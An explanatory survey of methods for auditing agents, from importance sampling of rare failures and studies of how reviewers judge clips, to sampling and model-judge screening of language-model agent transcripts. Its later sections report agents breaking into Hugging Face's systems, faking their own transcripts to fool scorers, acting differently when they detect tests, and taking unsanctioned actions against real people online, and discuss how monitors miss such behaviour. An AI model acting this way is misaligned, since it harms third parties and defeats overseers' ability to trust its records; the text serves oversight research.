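Uesato and colleagues controlled only how each episode started. A tester who works in a simulator can also control later steps, and the weight of an episode is then the product of the weights at all its steps. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the proposal distribution depend on the current state, so that it can favor failure more strongly when the system is already close to failing. They report variance at least two times lower than the methods they compared against, and an average error below 10%. Importance sampling is unbiased in theory, but a modest number of episodes can easily miss the failures with the largest weights, and the estimates then tend to be too low.

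*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step weights to test a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation. At each step a bump or hollow could appear in front of the robot. There were 10,000 possible combinations of position, width and height, all equally likely in the original distribution. A small network rated the danger of each combination. If any rating exceeded 0.3, the tester drew the terrain in proportion to the ratings, except for 1% of draws, which gave every combination an equal chance. If none did, all draws gave every combination an equal chance.

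This estimate puts the policy's failure rate at 3.58 per 10,000 episodes. At that rate, random testing would produce one failure in about 2,800 episodes, or about 43 in 120,000. He and colleagues ran about 120,000 targeted episodes and saw at least 681 failures of the original policy. They do not report how much this improved the precision of the estimate, and they warn that any improvement must be judged from the weights and outcomes. A few failures may account for most of the total weight, so seeing sixteen times as many does not make the estimate sixteen times as precise.

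Long episodes make uneven weights more likely. Drawing 1% of the terrain evenly limits the weight of each step to 100, but an episode in this test could last 30 steps, so the limit on the product is 100³⁰, which is too high to be useful. The tester therefore monitors the running product and returns to even sampling when it has drifted too far. In the paper's robot-arm simulations, the switch happens when the product falls below 0.01.

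The paper is mainly about training. After further training on the dangerous terrain, and with a switch to the newly trained policy when danger is high, the estimated failure rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. The same network was used to rate the terrain for training, operate the switch and select the test episodes. If it underrated the danger of some kind of terrain, the robot would get little practice on it, the switch would tend to keep using the old policy there, and the test would seldom include it. An auditor should build the proposal from a separate predictor, or at least from one not used to train the policy.

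He and colleagues also applied weights to trials of a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. Fifty trials gave a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The effective sample size was only 12.4, yet fifty random trials at the same rate would give a wider interval, from about 2% to 20%. The effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are overall, and a proposal that concentrates on failures can give a precise estimate of the failure rate even when the weights are uneven. But the interval comes from resampling the fifty trials, so it doesn't account for any heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in them.

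### Upper limits with a stated confidence

The rule of three and the Clopper–Pearson interval don't apply to weighted outcomes, which are no longer just 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that does. It requires a defensive mixture, so that no weight exceeds a known maximum W_max. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

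p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of episodes and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The middle term accounts for the variation the auditor has seen. The last term accounts for what the auditor may not have seen, such as a rare failure with the largest possible weight. The limit holds even if the predictor misses C, which affects only how tight the limit is.

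Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated controllers. Neither was trained by reinforcement learning, but the method uses only the starting states and the outcomes, so it would work the same way for a learned policy. In the first test, a car has to brake behind another one. They calculated which starting distances and speeds would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. It crashed from 0.845% of these starts, all near the edge of the set. They trained a classifier to find that region and drew part of the sample from it. The limit's excess over the true crash rate then shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, much faster than the 1/√N of the standard limit for random episodes.

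That pace can't last because a defensive mixture always includes some successful episodes. The weighted outcomes therefore keep some variance, and the 1/√N term eventually dominates.

The second test used a quadrotor that had to stay within a band of heights. The classifier missed some of the failures. With a million episodes and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted limit was 1.38% and the standard limit was 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. A regulator would probably make the same decision with either limit.

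Failures in these tests were more than ten times as common as the warehouse robot's, and the last term is a serious problem when failures are rarer. Suppose the auditor has a perfect predictor, draws half of the episodes from the original distribution and wants 95% confidence. W_max is then 2 and the last term is about 17/N. After 1,500 episodes, enough for a standard error of 10%, this term alone is 1.1%, or nineteen times the true rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.2% for 1,500 random episodes without a failure. By my calculation, the weighted limit becomes tighter than the standard one only after roughly 200,000 episodes. A few hundred well-chosen episodes can therefore give an auditor a good estimate of a rare failure rate, but the auditor needs far more to guarantee an upper limit close to it without trusting the predictor.

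## What reviewers conclude from the trajectories they are shown

Importance sampling uses weights to correct for the way the auditor chose the episodes. A reviewer who watches clips has to make a similar correction by judgement, often without knowing how the clips were chosen, and so can draw a wrong conclusion even from a good sample. Researchers have studied these judgements by showing people clips of agents and asking them to compare the agents, predict what one will do, or decide when to take over from it.

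### Telling a better agent from a worse one

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS, which picks clips around important states, on three Ms. Pac-Man agents they trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play, as a person would see when watching from the start for a limited time.

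People's odds of choosing correctly (the ratio of right to wrong choices) were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with first clips. Odds 2.4 times as high would raise a success rate of 60% to about 78%. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. People had trouble telling the two weaker agents apart with any clips, and could easily tell the best from the worst even with random ones.

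Clips from the start of the game were especially misleading when people compared the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early in the game, and people often called its play risky when they explained their choices. The clips showed the opening accurately, but viewers treated them as a sample of the whole game.

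In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the variant that also seeks diversity. The variant did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only when people compared the two weaker agents. People often explained their choice between these two by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker one. They chose correctly, but a single capture is poor evidence, since another set of clips might have shown a ghost catching the stronger one.

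These results come from three agents in one game. Different people could see different random clips, but everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS clips of a given agent. Recruiting more people would therefore not show whether another run of the algorithm would produce equally helpful clips. Participants also compared two agents, whereas an auditor often has to decide whether a single agent is good enough. Someone who can tell which of two agents is better may still have little idea how good either one is.

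Clips may also be the wrong evidence for some questions. Septon and colleagues asked people to work out agents' priorities, such as whether a simulated driver favoured speed or the right-hand lane. People saw either important states or frequent ones, and half the groups also saw bars that divided each action's estimated value into its sources, such as the reward expected from changing lanes. The bars helped more than the choice of states did, probably because agents with different priorities often take the same action. Important states helped in Pac-Man, and adding the bars helped further when the agents had similar priorities.

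### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people decide when to take control from a simulated highway driver. They compared a policy trained for 10,000 iterations, which crashed once per 700 time steps, with one trained for 3,000, which crashed once per 640. Someone who only counted crashes would need about 640,000 steps from each policy for the expected difference to be statistically significant. But the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the longer-trained one had learned to handle.

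Sixty people took part, in three groups. For each policy, one group saw ten critical states, another saw a one-minute run, and the third saw random states. Everyone then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control. Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. This group's trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but the difference was significant only on a question about whether people agreed with the policy's critical states.

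The critical states therefore helped people notice a difference that neither a short run nor random states had revealed. They also made people less willing to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues see this added trust as a benefit, but an auditor should be more cautious, because one policy failed in simple situations. Some crashes were unavoidable, since the policy could only steer and the cars around it were slower. The main comparison shows that people treated the two policies differently, but not that they would have taken over at the right moments. The ratings were also hypothetical, since nobody had to take the wheel in time.

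### Assuming that good behaviour carries over

Viewers can also assume too much from clips of an agent doing well. Frost and colleagues used an agent that usually reached its goal from the room where it had trained but usually failed from another room. Ten people in each group watched ten clips and then answered ten questions about the other room. Each question showed three possible continuations: one from the agent, one from a policy that always succeeded there, and one from a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

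A second task asked whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given position. It had between 17 and 21 people per group.

| Clips shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour (chance: 33%) | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual states | 36% | 69% |

Participants would have scored about 33% if they had learned nothing about the other room. Their score of 4% means that the random clips, though an accurate sample of behaviour in the training room, led them to expect the wrong behaviour in the other one. They most likely picked the successful continuation because they had seen the agent succeed. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

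Counterfactual clips, which showed the agent in the room the questions were about, largely removed the false expectation. But people's 36% accuracy was barely better than guessing, so they learned little about what the agent would do in that room even after watching it there.

The differences in the second task were not significant. That task used two policies, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than any group did. The low scores are consistent with people expecting too much of the agent, although guessing would also have lowered them.

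The 4% score is too far below chance to be bad luck, even with only ten people. It is much less certain how often viewers would be so badly misled elsewhere, because the experiment used a small gridworld and the score depended on the alternatives offered. Without the always-successful option, people who expected success would have had to pick something else.

A viewer who sees a warehouse robot brake for boxes on dry floors could easily assume, wrongly, that it also does so on wet ones. An auditor can make this mistake less likely by listing the conditions that the clips do not cover.

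### Overreacting to a selected failure

Viewers can also give too much weight to a clip of a failure. In a separate experiment with the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw hand-assembled sets of critical states, with at most one error in each set. The sixth group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of the time.

When one state in the set showed the policy taking the wrong action, people trusted the policy significantly less on all three measures. They were also more willing to take control, even in a situation where the choice of action mattered little. Leaving a critical state out of the set did not significantly reduce trust. People seem to react more strongly to a visible mistake than to an omission they have to notice themselves. With only about 12 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed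 a moderate effect of the omission.

It is hard to say whether the stronger reaction was an overreaction, because the sets did not come from a real policy and there was no true failure rate to compare with people's trust. Some people were also cautious whatever they saw. In the critical situations, almost half of those who had seen only correct actions still chose to take control.

The effect of a reviewer's reaction is easier to measure when the reviewer is a language model whose advice the researcher can test. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, used a language model to improve simple policies in ten environments. The model proposed a policy's settings, and a simulator ran the policy 20 times. A second call to the same model, the critic, then read some evidence about those runs and revised the settings. They compared three kinds of evidence:

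- one run whose reward was close to the average
- the best, worst and median runs
- the median run with statistics on all 20, such as the success rate, and an instruction to change little or nothing if the policy was already doing well.

The table gives results from 1,000 revisions in each condition. The highest possible reward is 500 in CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, and 3 in this version of Pong.

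| Evidence given to the critic | CartPole: average change in reward | CartPole: revisions that did harm | Pong: average change in reward | Pong: revisions that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run near the average | +16.0 | 29.3% | +0.64 | 28.8% |
| Best, worst and median runs | +5.6 | 30.4% | +0.16 | 32.3% |
| Median run, statistics and instruction | +45.3 | 13.7% | +0.87 | 12.4% |

Showing the critic three runs instead of one made its revisions less helpful on average. Abu Hara and colleagues attribute this to *salience bias*, in which the critic gives too much weight to the worst run even when most runs went well. In one case, a CartPole policy averaged 497 and its worst run scored 446. The critic changed five settings to address problems it saw in that run, and the average fell to under 10. In another, the critic described a failure in Pong as rare and seen in only one run, but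 still rewrote most of the settings, and the average fell from 2.75 to 0.15. A reviewer may thus overreact to a failure even after recognizing that it is rare.

The main figure for the bias is weaker than it looks. In 76.6% of the harmful CartPole revisions, the critic's reasoning mentioned the worst run and that run was below the median. But the worst run was below the median in all the harmful CartPole revisions, so the figure is only the share in which the critic mentioned it. If the critic mentioned the worst run equally often in its helpful revisions, the figure would not be evidence of bias. The corresponding figure for Pong was 31.3%.

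A breakdown of the Pong revisions is better evidence. When the median run was no better than the worst, so the failure was typical, revisions raised the reward by an average of 0.62. When the median run matched the best and only the worst was lower, revisions reduced the reward by an average of 0.35. Part of this difference would appear without any bias, because a policy already near the maximum has much more room to get worse than to improve.

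The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of runs. The critic that saw one run also received a fuller history of earlier attempts, and the most successful version had both the statistics and the instruction to leave good policies alone. Without that instruction, the average CartPole reward over the whole search fell from 475 to 438, barely above the three-run version's 432. In Pong it fell only from 2.51 to 2.40, still well above the three-run version's 1.83. The instruction therefore seems to account for most of the advantage in CartPole, and the median run and statistics for most of it in Pong.

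The worst run did not always do harm. The three-run version beat the one-run version on average reward over the whole search in six of the ten environments, including CartPole. This work does not give auditors a reason to keep all failures from reviewers. Abu Hara and colleagues wanted to improve a policy's average reward, for which a rare failure matters little, but the same failure may be the most important thing in an auditor's sample.

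Their system ran both the original and the revised policy and kept the better one, so a bad revision only wasted time. Audits often lack this safeguard, but an auditor can do something similar by treating a reviewer's conclusion as a prediction and testing it. If the reviewer concludes from one clip that the warehouse robot handles corners badly, the auditor can run new random episodes with corners before reporting it.

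### Losing the base rate

A reviewer can react sensibly to each failure and still misjudge how common failures are. Suppose the reviewer sees the five worst of 10,000 random warehouse episodes, and all five are failures. The warehouse robot, which fails six times in 10,000 on average, would produce at least five failures about 71% of the time. A robot that failed 600 times in 10,000 would almost always do so. The worse robot is therefore only 1.4 times as likely to produce five failed clips, so the clips provide almost no evidence about which robot the reviewer is watching.

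If the five clips were random episodes, five failures would be ten billion times as likely from the worse robot. The two sets of clips could look the same, so a reviewer can't interpret them without knowing how the auditor chose them and how many episodes the auditor chose from.

Amir and Amir recommend telling people how likely each state is, but the experiments described here do not show how much this would help. In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, for example, one group saw the win rate and the others saw critical states, but nobody saw both. So the study cannot show whether people would have reacted less strongly to the wrong action if they had known the policy won 95% of its games.

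### Confidence and preference as signs of understanding

Reviewers may not notice when they haven't seen enough. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, but they were no more confident. In the second experiment, accuracy was again higher with HIGHLIGHTS, and confidence again did not differ. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

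People's preferences can be just as misleading. Admoni and colleagues had 192 people watch two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rate a summary written by a language model and one made of HIGHLIGHTS clips. The written summary scored higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

Participants then tried to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. People who had the text did not perform significantly differently from people who had the clips for any of the three agents. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, the text made people significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

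Some people liked the text because it interpreted the agent's behaviour for them. One praised it for describing "information that isn't visible in the video". An auditor should treat that praise as a warning, because readers can't check such claims against the clips.

### Letting reviewers ask for trajectories

In all these experiments, people judged the agent from material that someone else had chosen. Interactive tools let reviewers ask for particular situations or explanations. Amir and Amir describe earlier systems of this kind for robots. Among them are one that answers questions such as why the robot turned left and another, by Hayes and Shah, that lets users ask what the robot does in different states. The question-answering system for phone-mast antennas described earlier works similarly. Admoni and colleagues suggest letting people question a language model about a policy, including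 what the agent would do in new situations, but leave this for future work.

The experiments on clips give some idea of what interactive tools could achieve. With such a tool, a viewer in Frost and colleagues' study could have asked to see the agent in the other room, replacing irrelevant clips with relevant ones. But the people who saw relevant clips still did little better than chance, so even when a tool finds the right trajectories, reviewers may still misinterpret them.

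Letting people ask for specific situations could help more when the clips leave some out, since people seem to be poor at noticing what is missing. A passenger can ask to see a red light without noticing that the clips don't include one, but has to think of red lights first. Amir and Amir designed their summaries partly so that users would not have to specify which states to look at, and they see the two approaches as complementary.

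Interactive tools can also hide the base rate. Suppose a reviewer searches 10,000 random warehouse episodes for those that start with a partly blocked aisle and a wet floor. On average, the search returns ten episodes, five of them failures. The reviewer may conclude that the robot fails half the time, unless the tool shows that only ten of the 10,000 episodes matched the search.

When a search finds no failures, the tool should also report how many trajectories met the search condition. If the reviewer asks for failures while the robot was carrying glass and the tool finds none, the robot may have carried glass 3,000 times without failing, or it may never have carried glass. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate with that load, but the reviewer can't set any limit if the robot never carried glass.

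A reviewer may also ask mainly for situations that confirm a first impression. The tool can counter this by pausing each episode before the important moment and asking the reviewer to predict what happens next, much as Frost and colleagues did in their first task. The auditor should choose at least some of these episodes, to include situations the reviewer did not think to ask about. If the reviewer's predictions are no better than chance, the auditor should not rely on that reviewer's overall verdict.

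## Choosing which transcripts of language-model agents to read

A language-model agent also follows a policy. Its state is the text it works from, which includes its instructions, its own earlier output and the replies from its tools. Its actions are the words it writes next, some of which are commands to a web browser or another program. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. The agent's trajectory is called a *transcript*. It often includes the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

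### Why transcripts are harder to sample and judge

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). At the reading speed assumed earlier, 300 tokens a minute, a person needs 56 hours to read one million tokens. The auditor therefore has to choose passages as well as transcripts, even though the only sign of a serious fault may be one command.

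The starting situations are also open-ended. The warehouse robot has three kinds of start, but people can ask a language model for anything, and nobody can list the requests with their probabilities. The replies vary just as widely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) calculate that even GPT-2 Small, an early, very small model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens.

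Deciding whether a language-model agent's episode failed usually takes judgement. Reviewers can disagree about whether an agent tried to deceive anyone, which is less clear-cut than whether a robot hit a shelf. Under a narrow definition, METR counted at least 20% of agents as showing interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of cheating the scorer. With about 1,300 transcripts, the sampling error on the 20% figure would be only about two percentage points, so the definition probably matters much more than the sample size.

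A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the episodes it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80% of test episodes and 5% of real ones as tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, while the rate in use is 0.95%. Running more test episodes would not remove this difference, even if the scenarios matched real use in every other respect.

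### Random transcripts and the pools they come from

Random sampling is still the best way to catch a common fault that nobody suspects, but only if the reader would recognise it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such a fault in the training of three Claude models. A technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the program that scores training episodes. A model rewarded for its chain of thought may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

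The forum version of the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argues that an inspector would probably have caught the error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of samples show a fault, 100 independent draws contain eight faulty ones on average, and the chance of drawing none is about one in 4,200. The post adds that someone must have told the inspector to look for exposed reasoning, since the inspector could otherwise read the faulty samples without noticing anything wrong. It also notes that early in development the available samples may not yet represent all the training environments.

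The pool of transcripts an auditor samples from can also be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's risk report, that certain safety classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Even a carefully drawn sample of flagged transcripts from those months would have contained none of this traffic. The raw transcripts still existed, so a random sample of them could have included it.

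Developers often combine several pools of transcripts. In a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic bases its alignment assessment partly on reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and an automated behavioural audit. These sources cover different distributions. Staff probably ask for more programming than customers do, training episodes come from whatever tasks the developer built, and the audit uses scenarios written to provoke bad behaviour. Readers can therefore learn little from a statement such as "we saw this behaviour only rarely" unless they know which pool the transcripts came from, how many there were and how they were chosen.

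### How METR assembled its transcripts

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much the method of selecting transcripts can matter. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They began with transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts.

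The investigators could test whether the 285 transcripts were enough because OpenAI had also given METR the contents of an improvised message board that the agents had used to exchange messages. METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the writers of only three of those among the transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

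Fifteen messages are too few for a firm conclusion, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Because the search misses some writers, the true share was probably a little higher, so the set the investigators had been studying held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

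On the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the test in the chosen week that contained the message board's address followed by the prefix agents put on their messages. This plain text search produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing METR's total to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact command that had sent the message. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the message-board activity. One miss in a sample of 100 supports a lower limit of about 95%, so "well over" is a reasonable best guess, but the sample doesn't guarantee it.

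The check also gives more weight to agents that sent many messages, just as sampling states gives more weight to long episodes. An agent that sent only one of the tens of thousands of messages had almost no chance of appearing in the sample of 100. The check is therefore better evidence that METR had the agents that wrote most of the messages than that it had nearly every agent involved.

After the second visit, METR's investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The wider set of transcripts covered the agents that wrote and read most of the messages, so the investigators could follow projects from one agent to the next. They also learned that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts.

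The resulting figures still depend on the rule that selected the transcripts. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, so those 700 are at most a few per cent of the total. The first percentage covers only agents that had found the message board, and even the second covers only agents given this kind of task, not agents in ordinary use. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR thinks that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

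The passages people read had been narrowed down further. On the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter asked whether the emotional language in the quoted reasoning was typical. Someone who appears to be one of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that the team was more likely to look at reasoning from points where agents made large advances. Like a HIGHLIGHTS summary, such excerpts show how the agents behaved at turning points and are a poor guide to their usual tone.

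### Screening transcripts with a model judge

Reading even 1,300 transcripts in full was out of the question, so METR had language models read them. Most of the work went to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The investigators ran twelve *sweeps*, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or trying to warn them:

1. The model read every part of every transcript, one context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) at a time.
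2. In each window, it listed the passages that best showed the behaviour. It explained each one, assigned it a subcategory where one applied, and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An AI agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, with some from every subcategory. It went back to the transcripts where necessary and wrote a report.
4. The investigators used these reports to decide what to read and check themselves.

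Including random passages in step 3 protects against a poor rating scale, because a reader who saw only the passages rated five would miss any that the judge had rated too low. It can't correct for passages that the judge never listed.

This kind of screen can find a great deal. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, and Kapoor and Stroebl's review of benchmark logs, described earlier, found behaviour nobody had reported. But a screen can miss behaviour that its instructions do not describe. An earlier METR sweep for deception missed the faked transcripts, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found examples during follow-up work and wrote a new sweep for transcript tampering, which led them to at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of faking, about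 7% of the set.

The wording of the question may explain the miss. In one of METR's earlier sweeps, the question was specifically about deceiving humans or evading detection by them, but the agents always said they were tampering to fool an automated scorer. A reader who sees an agent fake its records would probably report it under either wording, but a classifier is more likely to answer only the question it was given.

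Even the dedicated sweep missed cases that METR already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is a minimum, not an estimate of the rate. Auditors can test a screen on known cases like these, or plant some in the transcripts if they have none. All the faking METR found was small-scale and easy to spot once someone looked, so the sweep's success on those cases is little evidence of how it would do on subtle ones. Faking also damages the evidence, because a false command in a transcript will mislead even a perfect reader.

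When the behaviour is rare, the judge can raise many false alarms, and the auditor has trouble estimating how many cases it missed. Suppose 60 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 54 faulty transcripts and about 1,000 others, so only about one flagged transcript in twenty is faulty. People can read 1,050 transcripts, or at least the flagged passages. The six missed cases are among the roughly 99,000 transcripts that the judge passed. A random sample of 300 of these will almost certainly contain none of the six. If so, by the rule of three, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than 1% of the passed transcripts are faulty, so there could still be nearly a thousand missed cases.

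The judge can also misread transcripts. METR's reviewing agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code under an innocuous description, and the reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR warns that its picture of the agents may therefore be too charitable.

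The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Commenters on LessWrong object that such a reviewer would fail completely if the models were colluding, and ask whether the team could have used another company's model. METR saw no sign that the reviewer lied, but says it might not have noticed. A second model from a different developer would have been a sensible check, though two models can miss the same things. It would also have added to the cost, which METR estimates at about $400,000 in computing credits, or some $300 per transcript.

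An auditor can also use evidence from outside the transcripts, such as server logs, spending records or complaints, to pick transcripts that a reader of text alone might have passed over. METR used the message board to measure what its first selection had missed. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned of a problem from its network monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and only then began to review what the agent had written.

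### Grouping transcripts by similarity

Reviewers can use clustering to find questions to investigate, whereas they need a question before they can screen transcripts. Commonly, a language model writes a short summary of each transcript, and an algorithm such as K-means groups similar summaries. The reviewer then reads a few transcripts from each group. Docent, a tool from the research laboratory Transluce, combines clustering with screening. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, a language model searches the transcripts for it, and the tool groups the matches to show the different forms the behaviour takes.

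Clustering works well when many failures have the same cause. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems, created by changing the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7, because the model repeatedly made the same multiplication error. In a problem about sweetening coffee, 86% of another model's failures came from versions with one cup of water, where the model performed a needless unit conversion. A reviewer who grouped the failures by their inputs would have found either cause within minutes.

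Clustering transcripts by their summaries works less well for a brief event in a long transcript. If an agent uses three million tokens on a programming task and fakes one command, the summary of its transcript will be nearly the same as for an agent that faked nothing, so both transcripts end up in the same group. The auditor can cluster individual passages instead, which keeps the event visible but produces far more items to group. Either way, the reviewer reads only a few examples from each group, so a rare exception in a large group usually goes unread.

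### Automated auditors

An automated auditor creates new transcripts, whereas all the methods above choose among existing ones. Petri, a publicly released tool from Anthropic, uses one model to test another. A user writes a short *seed instruction*, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". The auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the people in it and simulates any tool outputs over many turns. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for a list of behaviours, so that people can read the worst ones first.

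Bloom, also from Anthropic, tests for one behaviour at a time. It takes a description of the behaviour, generates many different scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and reports how often and how strongly the behaviour appeared. Transluce's *investigator agents* are closer to the trained opponents in Go, because Transluce trains them to write prompts that draw a specified behaviour from the target.

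These tools search for failures, so they don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in real use. If a behaviour appears in 30 of 100 invented scenarios, 30% is its rate among the scenarios that this auditor model tends to write. That rate may still be useful for comparing models that face the same scenarios, and Anthropic's system card includes external comparisons made with Petri. The comparison is less fair when the auditor adapts to the target model, because each model then faces a different conversation.

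An invented scenario may also seem artificial, giving the target reason to suspect a test. An auditor can check the target's chain of thought for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A seed instruction, like a sweep, also covers only what its author thought of. AISI had not expected its agents to pursue real people to the extent they did, so probably no one there would have written a seed for that behavior.

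### AISI's 122 runs and the deployment rate

In a routine test in July 2026, AISI compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for an agent to attack, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 runs, the agent went beyond the test and took actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI reviewed all the runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and counted 19 such actions.

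| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the figure would have been about 21%, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1%.

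The usual confidence intervals don't apply to these shares either, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours, mainly from one sustained line of activity. Nine affected runs of Mythos 5 are therefore weaker evidence of how often it behaves this way than nine independent cases would be.

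The test conditions made such actions easier than they would be in public use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people online. AISI says that these configurations are not commercially available and that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

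Importance sampling cannot convert the 8% into a deployment rate, because AISI changed the system as well as the situations, and a model with its filters on is in effect a different policy. To estimate the deployment rate, an auditor would need random transcripts of the model as customers use it, and might need an enormous number of them for a behaviour this unusual.

The 10 runs are still strong evidence that the behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it. An auditor could repeat the test with the filters on, with a solvable task or with a clear prohibition, and compare how often the behaviour occurs under each condition. Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because in some of AISI's runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI calls its evidence so far mixed on how far the agents took the situation for a fictional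 exercise.

### Estimating rates too low to count

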